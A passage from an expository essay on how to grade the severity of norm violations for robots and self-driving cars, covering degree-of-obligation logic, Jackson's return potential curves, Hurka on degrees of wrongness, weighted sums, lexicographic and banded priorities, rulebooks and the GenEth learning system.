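Each accessible world $w$, meaning each way things could turn out, has a value $d(w)$. The logic rescales these values so that the worst world gets 0 and the best gets 1:

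$$N(w) = \frac{d(w) - d(w_{\min})}{d(w_{\max}) - d(w_{\min})}$$

If all the worlds are equally good, $N(w)$ is 1 for each of them. The strength of the obligation to make $p$ true is

$$O(p) = 1 - \max\{N(w) : p \text{ is false at } w\}$$

or 1 if $p$ is true in every accessible world.

Suppose the delivery robot can keep its distance (value 10), pass someone at 0.9 m (value 7) or pass them at 0.2 m (value 0). The normalized values are 1, 0.7 and 0. The best world in which the robot breaks the one-metre rule is the 0.9 m pass, so the rule's strength is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

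The 0.2 m pass does not change that figure, but it does affect another obligation. The obligation to keep at least half a metre away has a strength of 1, because it fails only in the world valued at 0. A pass at 0.9 m therefore breaks only an obligation of strength 0.3, while a pass at 0.2 m also breaks one of strength 1. In general, the strongest obligation that fails in a world has a strength of 1 minus that world's normalized value. The logic can thus express how bad a violation is without a separate measure of degree, because the values of the worlds already contain that information.

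Standard deontic logic is a special case, since an obligation has a strength above 0 exactly when it holds in all the best worlds. Gustafsson and colleagues prove that their axioms are sound and complete. They argue that degrees of obligation are not probabilities, because the probabilities of $p$ and $\neg p$ must add up to 1. If it doesn't matter whether the robot hums as it drives, humming and not humming should both have a strength of 0.

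The rescaling has the awkward consequence that a rule can weaken just because a much worse outcome becomes possible. Suppose that someone props open a stairwell door, and the robot could now knock a patient down the stairs, a world valued at −90. The 0.9 m pass now has a normalized value of 97/100, so the one-metre rule's strength falls from 0.3 to 0.03, although neither the rule nor the pass has changed. Any sufficiently terrible possibility would have the same effect, even if it involved no breach of the rule.

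Strengths can still be compared within one situation. The half-metre obligation falls from 1 to 0.1, so it is still a little over three times as strong as the one-metre rule. But a designer can't compare the rule's strength on Monday with its strength on Tuesday unless the worst possibility is equally bad on both days. One solution is to skip the division and use the raw loss of value. The mildest violation is 3 points worse than compliance whether or not the stairwell is open. However, strength measured this way no longer has a maximum of 1.

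Gustafsson and colleagues' motivating example compares a situation in which it is easy and safe to rescue people from a sinking cruise liner with one in which it is difficult and dangerous. They hold that you ought to attempt the rescue in both cases, but that the obligation is weaker in the second. However, if the only possible outcomes are that you rescue the people or leave them, the formula gives the obligation a strength of 1 in both cases, because leaving them is always the worst outcome. The second obligation becomes weaker once there is a chance that you drown too. If a rescue has a value of 100, staying away 0, and a failed attempt that also kills you −100, its strength is 0.5. This is the intended result, and it arises because the strength depends on what other outcomes are possible, but the possibility of an unrelated disaster valued at −100 would weaken the obligation just as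 much.

Norms with a continuous scale are a bigger problem for this model. If a pass at 0.99 m is almost as good as one at a metre, and a pass at 0.999 m is better still, the mildest violation of the one-metre rule is barely bad at all, so the rule's strength falls towards 0. The strength of a speed limit outside a school would also fall towards 0, however dangerous it is to drive past at 90 km/h. A threshold norm keeps its strength in this model only if crossing the threshold itself makes things noticeably worse.

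The logic also takes the values of worlds as given. These values could come from ranking situations by how many obligations they satisfy, as Gabbay and Schlechta (2008) suggest in *A semantics for obligations*. In their example, someone ought to post a letter and water the flowers, so a situation can satisfy two obligations, one or none. If these counts served as values in Gustafsson and colleagues' formula, each obligation would have a strength of 0.5. With ten independent obligations, each would have a strength of 0.1. Counting therefore can't make one obligation stronger than another without added weights, which would already be measures of strength.

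Gustafsson and colleagues extend their model to moral dilemmas, which the basic version excludes because $O(p)$ and $O(\neg p)$ can't both be above 0. They give each incommensurable value its own ranking $N_i$ and let the obligation be as strong as it is under the value that supports it most:

$$O(p) = \max_i \left(1 - \max\{N_i(w) : p \text{ is false at } w\}\right)$$

In the Greek myth, Agamemnon must kill his daughter or the fleet he commands can't sail. As a father, he gives a value of 1 to sparing her and 0 to killing her, and as a commander he does the reverse. Each act is then obligatory to degree 1. The extended logic doesn't combine the two into an obligation to do both, so it avoids a contradiction.

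But this version doesn't distinguish tragic dilemmas from trivial ones. If the delivery robot can protect a patient from injury only by arriving five seconds late, protecting the patient is obligatory to degree 1 under safety, and arriving on time is obligatory to degree 1 under punctuality. The rescaling stretches every value to fill the range from 0 to 1, however little is at stake. Someone who believes the values have no common measure may accept this, but a robot would need another basis for choosing.

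### Strength and tolerance as separate features

Both models so far reduce a norm to a single strength. *A Conceptual and Measurement Model for Norms and Roles* (Jackson, 1963) describes the return potential model, which represents a norm as a curve. The horizontal axis shows amounts of some behaviour, and the vertical axis shows how much the members of a group would approve or disapprove of each amount. In one study at a telephone company, the behaviour was overstaying a lunch break, and the amounts ranged from hardly ever to almost always. Respondents rate each amount on a nine-point scale, and the curve plots the average ratings.

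The range of tolerable behaviour is the part of the horizontal axis where the curve is above zero, meaning the group approves. Intensity is how strongly the group feels, measured as the curve's average distance from zero. Suppose a hospital asks visitors in its lobby and staff in its rehabilitation gym to rate the robot's distance from people on a scale from −4 to +4, with these invented results.

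| Distance | Lobby | Rehabilitation gym |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | −1 | −4 |
| 0.4 m | −1 | −3 |
| 0.6 m | −1 | +2 |
| 0.8 m | −1 | +3 |
| 1.0 m | +1 | +4 |
| 1.2 m | +1 | +4 |

The lobby norm is strict but weak. It allows no pass closer than a metre, but its intensity is only 1. The gym norm is more lenient, since the room is cramped and staff accept 0.6 m. Its intensity is higher, at 20/6 (about 3.3), because a robot that brushes against patients learning to walk could knock them over. A pass at 0.8 m is therefore a mild violation in the lobby and fully acceptable in the gym, a difference that a single weight for each place could not represent.

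A curve also shows severity directly, as the amount of disapproval at a given distance. The product model is the special case in which disapproval rises in a straight line from the edge of the tolerated range, with the norm's strength as the slope. The lobby curve doesn't fit this model, because visitors mind a pass at 0.8 m as much as one at 0.2 m. Jackson expects a right to produce another shape, in which people mildly approve of an act up to some limit, beyond which disapproval rises steeply.

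Intensity includes approval of good conduct as well as disapproval of violations, so it doesn't measure only how bad violations are. A norm that earns warm praise when people follow it and indifference when they break it can have the same intensity as one that earns indifference when followed and harsh criticism when broken. To distinguish such norms, Jackson uses a separate index, the potential return difference, which subtracts total disapproval from total approval. It is −2 for the lobby and +6 for the gym.

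The range of tolerable behaviour is also hard to measure. Jackson tried its length, its share of all the behaviour in the survey, and the area under the approved part of the curve, and found that all three depended on the units and range of the scales. In the lobby, visitors approve of two of the six distances. If the hospital had also asked about four distances beyond 1.2 m, visitors would presumably have approved of six of the ten, although the norm would be the same.

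Averages can hide disagreement too. An average rating of −1 could mean that everyone is slightly annoyed, or that half the visitors choose −4 and the other half choose +2. Jackson calls the level of agreement "crystallization". In a study of authority in mental hospitals, he found signs that staff in some hospitals felt less strongly about norms they agreed on. *Opinions as Norms* later multiplied intensity by crystallization to get a norm's "normative power".

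Some definitions of norm strength include tolerance. *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms* defines norm strength as consistency × accuracy × specificity. Consistency is agreement between people's expectations, accuracy is how well those expectations predict what others do and believe, and specificity is how narrow the range of acceptable behaviour is. Under this definition, the gym norm is weaker because it tolerates 0.6 m, however angry staff would be about a pass at 0.4 m. The index suits research on how norms form, but using it to weight severity would make violations of lenient norms look less serious than they are.

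### The missing experiment

An experiment could test the product model by varying norm strength and violation size independently while holding outcomes and intentions fixed. For norms of strength 2 and 20, the model predicts that increasing the shortfall from 0.1 m to 0.8 m raises severity by 1.4 for the weak norm and 14 for the strong one. If severity were instead the sum of strength and shortfall, the increase would be the same for both norms. Researchers would have to allow for ceiling effects, since people who rate a slight breach of a strong norm near the top of the scale have little room to rate a large one higher. Malle suspected a similar compression in his second study and lengthened his scale.

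No published experiment seems to have used this design to measure judged severity, though several have done part of it. In *Risk, sanctions and norm change*, respondents said whether they would sanction someone who stood less than a metre away in a queue during the COVID-19 pandemic. They were about 5 percentage points more likely to say they would if most people would, and about 7 points more likely if most people approved of sanctioning. The questions varied the social support for enforcement, but the violation was always "less than 1 m". *Cultural influences on the effects of social norm appeals* varied norm strength by telling students that a majority or only a small number of fellow students condemned wasting food. It measured their attitudes and intentions, not how bad they thought wasting a particular amount was.

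*Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* varies the severity of the violation, but for only one norm. Participants rated how appropriate it was to contribute each possible amount in a group task. More than half rated contributing nothing as very inappropriate, and half rated contributions of one to three units as at least somewhat inappropriate. Half rated each amount above nine as at least somewhat appropriate. The ratings resemble one of Jackson's curves, but a curve for a single norm can't show whether the curve for a stronger norm would be steeper or just lower everywhere.

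### Whether wrongness has degrees

Hurka argues that wrong acts can differ in how seriously wrong they are. According to him, some of the ancient Stoics held that all moral wrongs are equal, and a philosopher today might argue that an act is either permitted or not, so it can't be more or less wrong. Hurka accepts that wrongness itself doesn't come in degrees, but he compares the seriousness of a wrong to height. A person is either over six feet tall or not, yet someone who is six feet ten is over six feet by much more than someone who is six feet one. A violation metric has the same structure, since a norm is either violated or not, but some violations are more serious than others.

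Hurka needs a moral theory in which the features that make acts wrong have degrees, and he uses W. D. Ross's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) describes the prima facie duty, a duty that holds other things being equal, as the most innovative element of Ross's theory. Examples include keeping promises and helping others. When prima facie duties conflict, their strengths determine what a person ought to do overall.

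Hurka considers one view on which the seriousness of a wrong depends only on the absolute strength of the duty the act violates, and another on which it depends on the gap in strength between that duty and any duty the act fulfils. If one act violates a duty of strength 10 and fulfils one of strength 6, while another violates a duty of strength 6 and fulfils one of strength 1, the first is worse by absolute strength (10 against 6), but the second is worse by the gap (5 against 4).

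The gap view works well for duties to do good. Suppose you ought to save ten people from drowning but save only six so as not to miss the start of a TV show. If severity depended on the duty's absolute strength, this would be as bad as saving nobody. On the gap view, severity depends only on the four people you failed to save. The product model gives the same result, since a duty of strength 10 with four tenths left undone gives a severity of 4. The fraction alone would not be enough because, as Hurka points out, it would make giving someone one candy instead of two worse than saving six people instead of ten.

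Hurka is less convinced by the gap view for duties such as not killing. Suppose that killing an innocent person is permissible only if it saves at least twenty lives, and a doctor kills one person to save nineteen with the victim's organs. The gap is one life, so on the gap view the killing is no more serious than failing to save one person. Derek Parfit accepts something like this and calls such a killing only "slightly wrong". Hurka finds that hard to believe, but he also rejects the idea that killing one person to save nineteen is as bad as killing one to save nobody. He proposes a mixed view that gives weight to both absolute strength and the gap. With equal weights, the three views compare as follows, where one unit is the seriousness of wrongly failing to save one life.

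| Lives saved by killing one person | Absolute strength | Gap | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 20 | 15 | 17.5 |
| 19 | 20 | 1 | 10.5 |
| 20 | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |

On the mixed view, the act is permissible at twenty lives but has a seriousness of 10.5 at nineteen. The product model can't reproduce that jump, because its severity approaches zero as the violation does. A designer who agreed with Hurka could add a fixed penalty for any violation, proportional to the norm's strength, and a further penalty that grows with the degree of violation. The jump would also solve the problem that continuous scales cause for Gustafsson and colleagues, since even the mildest violation would be noticeably bad. The robot's distance rule might warrant a fixed penalty if it protects a person's right to their own space, but not if its only purpose is to reduce the total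 amount of fright.

Hurka allows that others may not share his intuitions, and that applying the gap view to every duty is defensible and tidier. Some theories can't use any of these measures in full. Kant's test for lying promises is whether it would be self-contradictory for everyone to act in the same way. A contradiction has no degrees, so by this test a lying promise to have lunch seems as seriously wrong as murder. A theory that builds the exception into the rule, as in "never kill except to save at least twenty", can rank murder as worse than promise-breaking. But it treats killing to save two and killing to save nineteen alike, since both break the rule.

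Martin Peterson goes further than Hurka, arguing that rightness itself comes in degrees. According to Andrić and Tanyi (2015), in *Multi-dimensional consequentialism and degrees of rightness*, the central claim of his 2013 book is that several irreducible moral aspects jointly determine an act's moral status. If one policy is best for total well-being and another for equality, neither is entirely right. Sinhababu (2018), in *Scalar Consequentialism the Right Way*, likewise holds that rightness and wrongness vary on a continuous scale. *More Right than Wrong* proposes dropping Ross's separate idea of an overall duty and speaking only of what we have most duty to do.

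Crisp (2016), in *Rightness, Parsimony, and Consequentialism*, defends the standard view that rightness has no degrees against the charge that it leads to "deontic leaps", sudden changes from permitted to forbidden that Ausín and Peña also object to. Grading seriousness makes this charge much weaker. On the gap view, two acts on either side of the line differ only slightly in seriousness, even though one is right and the other is wrong. Part of the dispute may be verbal, since Hurka treats Peterson's "more right" as equivalent to his own "less seriously wrong".

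The seriousness of a wrong matters when an agent is uncertain. Hurka discusses an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson, in which a doctor can choose among three treatments. One of the first two would cure the patient completely and the other would kill him, but the doctor can't tell which is which. The third would safely cure him almost completely. Choosing the third is certain to be wrong in light of all the facts, because one of the others would have been better, whereas each of the others has only a 50% chance of being wrong. A machine that minimized its probability of acting wrongly would therefore take a 50% risk of killing the patient. If the fatal treatment has a seriousness of 100 and the incomplete cure has a seriousness of 1, the expected seriousness is 50 for either of the first two treatments and 1 for the third.

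## Choosing between violations of different norms

A self-driving car behind a broken-down vehicle can wait, which violates a norm about making progress, or drive around it, which violates a norm about staying in its lane. Even with measurements of both violations, someone has to decide how much progress justifies a given departure from the lane in order to choose between them.

Halder and colleagues use this scene as a running example. Their car should avoid collisions, make progress and stay in its lane, in that order of priority. Each of five possible trajectories has a whole-number violation score for each norm, with 0 for compliance.

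| Trajectory | What the car does | Collision | Progress | Lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Passes the vehicle, fails to return to its lane | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B | Passes the vehicle and returns to its lane | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | Gets furthest, fails to return to its lane | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| D | Stays in its lane and hits the vehicle | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| E | Stays in its lane behind the vehicle | 0 | 5 | 0 |

### Weighted sums

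The most common method multiplies each norm's violation score by a weight, adds the results and picks the option with the lowest total. With a weight of 10 for collisions and 1 for each of the other norms, B scores 2, A 3, C 4, E 5 and D 14, so the car passes the vehicle and returns to its lane. If the designer raises the lane weight to 5, B scores 6 and E still scores 5, so the car waits. The choice changes at a lane weight of 4, and the norms provide no basis for setting the weight above or below that value.

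The total depends on the units the designer uses to measure each violation, as does the robustness of two rules joined by "and". Halder and colleagues add that suitable weights vary greatly between scenarios and that people easily misinterpret them.

More seriously, enough minor violations can outweigh a grave one. Suppose oncoming traffic blocks the other lane, leaving only D and E, and a long wait raises E's progress penalty to 15. With the original weights, E scores 15 and D scores 14, so the car drives into the broken-down vehicle to avoid waiting. A collision weight of 1,000 would only make the car wait longer before hitting the vehicle.

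*ASTOR* (2026), a benchmark for turning users' preferences into optimisation problems, writes the method as

$$\min_x \; f_0(x) + \sum_i w_i v_i(x)$$

where $v_i$ is the size of violation $i$, $w_i$ is its weight and $f_0$ is whatever the system was trying to minimise in the first place, such as travel time. Violations therefore trade off against convenience as well as against each other. A designer can exclude the worst outcomes with hard constraints, but then the planner has no solution when every option breaks one.

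Minimizing a weighted sum of violations rules out some reasonable compromises, whatever the weights. Suppose a robot has three routes, which violate two norms with severities (0, 10), (10, 0) and (6, 6). If the weights are $w_1$ and $w_2$, the compromise has a total of $6(w_1 + w_2)$, while the lower total of the two extreme routes is at most $5(w_1 + w_2)$. The weighted sum therefore can't select the compromise, even if everyone affected would prefer it.

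Weighted sums handle some cases well without tuning. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* uses weighted violation counts and points out that breaking both a norm and the norm about making up for it always scores worse than breaking only the first. A delivery robot that comes too close without giving a warning therefore scores worse than one that comes equally close but gives a warning, whatever positive weights the designer picks.

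### Lexicographic order

Lexicographic order works like alphabetical order. It compares options on the most important norm and looks at the next norm only if they tie. In *ASTOR*'s notation, the planner solves

$$\operatorname{lex\,min}_x \; \big(V_1(x), \dots, V_K(x), f_0(x)\big)$$

where $V_1$ is the total violation of the norms in the top priority tier, $V_2$ is the total for the next tier, and so on. The original objective comes last. Norms in the same tier can still trade off, as in the vacuum robot researchers' violation enumeration language.

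In the broken-down-vehicle example, D ranks last because it is the only trajectory with a collision. E ranks fourth because its progress cost is 5, while A, B and C each have a cost of 1. The lane norm then determines the order of those three, which makes the full ranking B, A, C, E, D. Avoiding a long wait can no longer outweigh a crash, and the designer didn't have to choose any weights.

The method works poorly when scores are exact measurements. Halder and colleagues compare an option with scores of (3.005, 100) to one with scores of (3.006, 2), where lower is better. The first wins because it is better by 0.001 on the top norm, although it is fifty times worse on the other. Exact ties between measurements are rare, so lower-ranked norms would hardly ever affect the decision. In the vehicle example, C makes slightly more progress than A or B, so an exact comparison would put C first even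 though the car never gets back into its lane.

A planner that ignores small differences, such as those below 0.01, can rank options in a cycle. Suppose options P, Q and R have violation scores of (3.000, 3), (3.008, 2) and (3.016, 1), where the first number is for the higher-priority norm and lower scores are better. Q ranks above P because the planner ignores the gap of 0.008 and Q scores better on the lower-priority norm. R ranks above Q for the same reason. But P ranks above R because their gap of 0.016 is too large to ignore, so the planner has no best option.

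### Severity bands

Halder and colleagues avoid such cycles by sorting the violations of each norm into fixed bands. Band 0 contains only full compliance, band 1 covers small violations up to a chosen threshold, band 2 covers the next range, and the last band has no upper limit. The planner compares band numbers lexicographically. They argue that the bands also fit how people think about severity, since exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 km/h is practically the same as exceeding it by 1 km/h, but exceeding it by 10 km/h is much worse.

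Suppose the bands are 1 unit wide for the top norm and 10 units wide for the lower one. Costs of (3.005, 100) become (4, 10), and costs of (3.006, 2) become (4, 1). The options now tie on the top norm, so the lower norm determines their order, which reverses. The costs in the vehicle example are also band numbers. A, B and C fall into the same progress band, so C loses its tiny advantage and B ranks first.

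Banding also lets a planner replace the whole list of costs with one number. In the example, collisions have one band above zero, progress has six and lane-keeping has three. The combined score is

$$s = 32 \times \text{collision} + 4 \times \text{progress} + \text{lane}$$

which gives 5 for B, 6 for A, 7 for C, 20 for E and 48 for D. The lane cost is never more than 3, so it can't make up for one band of progress, which is worth 4. Progress and lane together never exceed 27, so they can't make up for a collision, which is worth 32. This is a weighted sum, but the number of bands determines the weights. It works because each norm has a limited number of bands. With exact measurements, a single score that reproduces lexicographic order generally doesn't exist.

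Bands reduce the problem of tiny differences but don't remove it. Costs of 3.1 and 3.9 now count as equal, but 2.999 and 3.001 fall into different bands, so a difference of 0.002 can still override every lower norm. The last band causes another problem because it has no upper limit. In the example and in the main driving experiments, collisions have only one band above zero, so a scratch and a fatal crash have the same collision cost. If the car could not avoid hitting someone, this norm would give it no reason to brake. Halder and colleagues note that a designer can choose other bands, and several bands based on impact energy would fix this.

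In a simple simulation of banding, a point moved along a line, and each of eight ranked norms required it to be above or below some height at a given moment. In one run with five bands per norm, the banded planner violated the second norm more than an exact planner did, which allowed it to satisfy the third norm when the exact planner could not. On average, its violations exceeded the exact planner's by up to 0.9 per norm, where the bands covered costs from 0 to 10. Across 10,000 random scenarios, the average error shrank as the number of bands grew. However, this measure counts every departure from exact lexicographic order as an error, including the reversals that bands are meant to produce.

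Halder and colleagues also tested the banded planner on their 1,750 CommonRoad scenarios, with 12 ranked norms. They compared it with the standard "preemptive" method, which finds the best possible result for the top norm, holds that result fixed while it optimises the next norm, and so on. The preemptive planner found no feasible plan in 51.3% of scenarios, perhaps partly because their implementation enforced each fixed result by discarding random samples that missed it. In the remaining scenarios, the two planners' plans were almost equally good, but the preemptive planner took 4.9 seconds on average and the banded planner took 0.38 seconds. The preemptive planner is too slow to be useful, because each plan covers only the next 3 seconds. The banded planner is also too slow for a car that replans every 0.2 seconds, so it still needs faster hardware or code.

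The researchers then had five other search methods minimize the same combined score. Their own method did at least as well in 74% to 93% of scenarios, depending on the competitor. These results measure how well the planner finds trajectories with low scores, so they do not show whether the norms are in a sensible order.

In the busy-intersection test, the car moved aside for an ambulance because the norm of making way for ambulances ranked third, above lane-keeping, which ranked sixth. Later, as the car prepared to cross, it braked hard when an impatient driver cut in front of it.

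### Rulebooks

Ranking every norm forces a designer to settle questions that may have no agreed answer. Censi and colleagues therefore allow an incomplete ranking. Their "rulebook" is a set of violation metrics in which two rules can be ranked one above the other, ranked equally, or left unranked. According to Wongpiromsarn (2026) in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, avoiding collisions clearly takes priority over using turn signals correctly, but protecting property and protecting animals can't be compared.

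An outcome $x$ is at least as good as an outcome $y$ if, for every rule that $x$ violates more than $y$ does, there is a higher-priority rule that $x$ violates less:

$$r(x) > r(y) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{there is some } r' > r \text{ with } r'(x) < r'(y)$$

If the rules form a complete ranking, this is lexicographic order. If they don't, it's possible that neither $x$ nor $y$ is at least as good as the other, in which case the rulebook doesn't determine which to choose.

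Censi and colleagues illustrate this with a car that is approaching an obstacle and has four possible trajectories. In this simplified version, each trajectory either violates a rule or doesn't, except for the preference for short paths, which is a matter of degree.

| Trajectory | Blocked by obstacle | Crosses lane boundary | Too close to obstacle | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
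| Squeeze past | No | No | Yes | Short |
| Swing out | No | Yes | No | Long |
| Swing wide | No | Yes | No | Longest |

Getting past the obstacle ranks highest and path length ranks lowest. Lane-keeping and clearance rank in between, and neither has priority over the other. Stopping is worse than the other three options because only it breaks the top rule. Swinging out is better than swinging wide because its path is shorter and the two are otherwise equal. Squeezing past can't be compared with either of them because it is worse on clearance but better on lane-keeping, and all three satisfy the only higher rule.

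Squeezing past is comparable with neither swinging out nor swinging wide, so it is not tied with swinging out. If it were, it would have to beat swinging wide, which is worse than swinging out. A designer can settle the choice later by adding a priority. Squeezing past is best if lane-keeping ranks above clearance, and swinging out is best if clearance ranks higher.

In the broken-down-vehicle example, suppose a rulebook ranks avoiding collisions first and doesn't rank progress and lane-keeping against each other. B beats A and C because it departs less from the lane and makes the same progress. D is worst because it collides. But B and E aren't comparable, so the rulebook rules out three trajectories and leaves the car to choose between passing (B) and waiting (E). Ranking progress above lane-keeping selects B, and the opposite ranking selects E.

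This flexibility lets different people make different decisions. Censi and colleagues would ideally have national regulations set the main priorities after public debate, then have developers settle the rest until the ranking is complete. They prove that three kinds of change preserve every strict preference already in the rulebook: adding a priority between unranked rules, merging equally ranked rules into one, and adding a new rule below all the others. The designer can merge equally ranked rules by taking a weighted sum with positive weights, which allows trade-offs within a level but not between levels. A regulator who inserts a new rule near the top may overturn existing preferences.

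The developer's share of the decisions can be substantial. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, completes the ranking before searching for a plan, and notes that the best plan under the completed ranking is also optimal under the original one. However, in the vehicle example both B and E are optimal under the original rulebook, so whoever completes the ranking decides whether the car waits. Priorities may also need to change with the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, gives the example of an ambulance on duty, which may prioritize progress over the rules of the road and drive against traffic.

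Ranked rules in a rulebook are as rigid as any lexicographic order. In another of Censi and colleagues' examples, a car that can't stop must either hit an object in its lane or swerve into an oncoming vehicle. They split the collision rule in two and rank avoiding collisions that are the car's fault above avoiding collisions that others cause, so the car hits the object. Taken literally, this ranking would also make a car accept a violent crash that was someone else's fault to avoid a light scrape that was its own fault.

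Thresholds soften this rigidity. In Wongpiromsarn's risk-aware rulebooks, each rule has a measure of risk, such as the expected violation or the average violation in the worst 10% of cases, and a largest acceptable value $\gamma$. The planner compares only the excess:

$$\max(\text{risk} - \gamma,\, 0)$$

With a threshold of 3.01 on the top norm, costs of 3.005 and 3.006 both have an excess of 0, so the choice depends on the lower norm. With a threshold of 3, the excesses are 0.005 and 0.006, so the choice again depends on a difference of 0.001. Thresholds therefore work best when at least one option is acceptably safe, whereas bands also help when every option is bad.

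### GenEth: learning from ethicists' verdicts

A program can try to infer weights or priorities from cases in which ethicists agree on the right action, instead of relying on a designer to set them. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, developed this approach because Ross's theory of prima facie duties gives no procedure for resolving conflicts between duties.

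*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes MedEthEx, an early system that advises health workers on whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. An ethicist scores each action on each duty with a whole number from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for maximal satisfaction. For the duty to prevent harm, for example, −1 means that the action will probably lead to some preventable harm, and −2 means that it will lead to severe preventable harm.

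The program works with differences, which are the preferred action's numbers minus the other action's. It learned from four cases.

| Patient refuses | Preferred action | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, because of long-held religious beliefs | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| A drug for mild symptoms, because of false rumours | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months, in denial about having cancer | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
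| Simple surgery that would transform their life, because of depression | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

The principle it learned was to challenge a refusal that isn't fully autonomous if accepting it would cause any harm or a severe loss of benefit. The patients who refused the drug and the surgery both made decisions that were less than fully autonomous and would cause no harm. The verdicts differ because of the degree of benefit at stake, which was much greater in the surgery.

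No weighted sum can reproduce these verdicts. Let $h$, $b$ and $a$ be positive weights for harm, benefit and autonomy. Accepting the refusal of the antibiotic requires $3a > 4h + 4b$. Trying again with the chemotherapy patient requires $2h + 2b > 2a$, and therefore $4h + 4b > 4a$. Together these imply $3a > 4a$, which is impossible. A strict ranking of the duties fails too, because the antibiotic verdict requires ranking autonomy first, which would rule out trying again with the chemotherapy patient.

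However, whether weighted sums fail depends on the numbers the ethicist assigned. If respecting a fully autonomous decision counted as +10 instead of +2, weights of 1 for harm, 1 for benefit and 1.5 for autonomy would reproduce all four verdicts.

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) extends the method to other kinds of dilemma. If two cases have identical numbers but opposite verdicts, the ethicist must add a duty or widen the range of degrees to distinguish them. In the main example, a driver is speeding, drifting out of lane or about to hit something, and the car must decide whether to take control. The duties are to prevent collisions, stay in lane, respect the driver's autonomy, keep to the speed limit and prevent imminent harm to people.

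GenEth uses inductive logic programming, a machine learning method that searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. It starts with a one-clause rule that makes every action preferable to every other. In the first case, the driver changes lanes to avoid an object, and the ethicist says to leave the driver in control, which is better for autonomy by 2 and equal on the other duties. The program raises the clause's minimum difference in autonomy to −1, which is just enough to reject the opposite verdict. In the next case, the driver is weaving across the lane with nothing ahead, and the ethicist says to take control, which is better for lane-keeping by 2 and worse for autonomy by 2. The existing clause would reject this verdict, so the program adds a second clause that accepts any action at least 1 better for lane-keeping. It also tightens the original clause to stop it accepting the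 choice to leave the weaving driver in control.

After six cases, the principle says that an action is preferable to the alternative if at least one of these conditions holds:

- it is at least 1 better for staying in lane
- it is at least 1 better for preventing collisions
- it is at least 1 better for preventing harm
- it is at least 1 better for the speed limit and no more than 1 worse for preventing harm
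- it is no more than 1 worse for staying in lane, autonomy, the speed limit and preventing harm

Suppose someone is driving far over the limit for no good reason. Compared with leaving the driver alone, taking control scores 4 higher on the speed limit, 2 lower on autonomy and the same on preventing harm, so the car takes control under the speed-limit clause. If the driver is rushing a passenger to hospital, taking control scores 2 higher on the speed limit but 2 lower on preventing harm. The speed-limit clause no longer applies, and the harm clause favours leaving the driver alone. But the principle barely uses the size of the speeding violation. If an ethicist rated mild speeding at −1 and intervention at +1, the difference would be 2, and the car would take control just as it does in the first case.

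The case of the broken-down vehicle shows a larger gap in the principle. Suppose the driver is about to hit the vehicle, and the car could take control and steer around it by crossing the lane boundary. An ethicist might rate taking control 2 points better for preventing collisions and for preventing harm, and 2 points worse for staying in lane and for autonomy. The collision clause then makes taking control preferable, but the lane clause makes leaving the driver in control preferable, because that is 2 points better for staying in lane. Both actions are therefore preferable under the principle, even though leaving the driver in control ends in a crash.

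Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases can't cover everything and expect further cases to refine the principle. The broken-down vehicle would be a useful case to add. If the ethicist said to take control, the program would have to narrow the lane clause, for instance by excluding actions that score more than 1 lower on preventing harm. This would remove the contradiction without changing the verdict on the weaving driver. But it would not help the car choose between passing and waiting, because making progress isn't one of the duties.

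To evaluate GenEth, Anderson and Anderson gave five ethicists 28 questions about four kinds of dilemma: reminding patients about medication, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with the system in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. All five agreed with it on 17 questions, and a majority did on each of the other 11. The dilemmas about reconsidering treatment caused the most disagreement.

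That result is less impressive than it looks. About 60% of the questions came from the cases used to train the system, so it should have got them right. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with it every time. Without that person, agreement falls to 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. The test also covered only which action was better, so it didn't check the degrees.

Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object that ethicists' intuitions supply both the verdicts and the degrees. They cite evidence that irrelevant features can sway moral intuitions, and argue that professional ethicists are no more reliable than other people. Their support for this second claim is indirect, since the review they cite is about whether ethicists behave consistently with their beliefs. But their objection about degrees is strong, because an ethicist who can widen the scale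 whenever two verdicts clash isn't measuring violations independently of the verdicts that the measurements are supposed to explain.

Hooker and Kim also imagine a company that gives false testimony to send an innocent manager to prison because this will raise its share price. If one shareholder gains a benefit of 1, rating the violation of the manager's autonomy at −2 is enough to condemn the plan. If 10,000 shareholders each gain 1, the rating has to be −10,001, although the company has done the same thing to the manager. This is a powerful objection to adding up duties, but it is less damaging to GenEth, which doesn't add them. With the right training cases, the program can learn a clause that rejects any action that is much worse for autonomy, however large the benefit.

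Anderson and Anderson argue that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree. Hooker and Kim reply that declining to choose is a choice. For example, a car that doesn't decide whether to pass a broken-down vehicle or wait behind it ends up waiting.

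## How condemnation grows with the amount of wrongdoing

People's condemnation usually rises with the amount of wrongdoing, but often much more slowly. The ethicists who trained GenEth scored a mild violation at −1 and a serious one at −2. A program that added up such scores would treat the serious violation as exactly twice as bad, which people seldom do.

### Three meanings of "proportional"

Suppose people rate from 0 to 100 how wrong it was for the delivery robot to come too close. These invented ratings show three patterns that someone might loosely call proportional.

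| Shortfall | Rising | Straight line | Doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 40 | 25 | 7.5 |
| 0.2 m | 50 | 30 | 15 |
| 0.4 m | 57 | 40 | 30 |
| 0.8 m | 60 | 60 | 60 |

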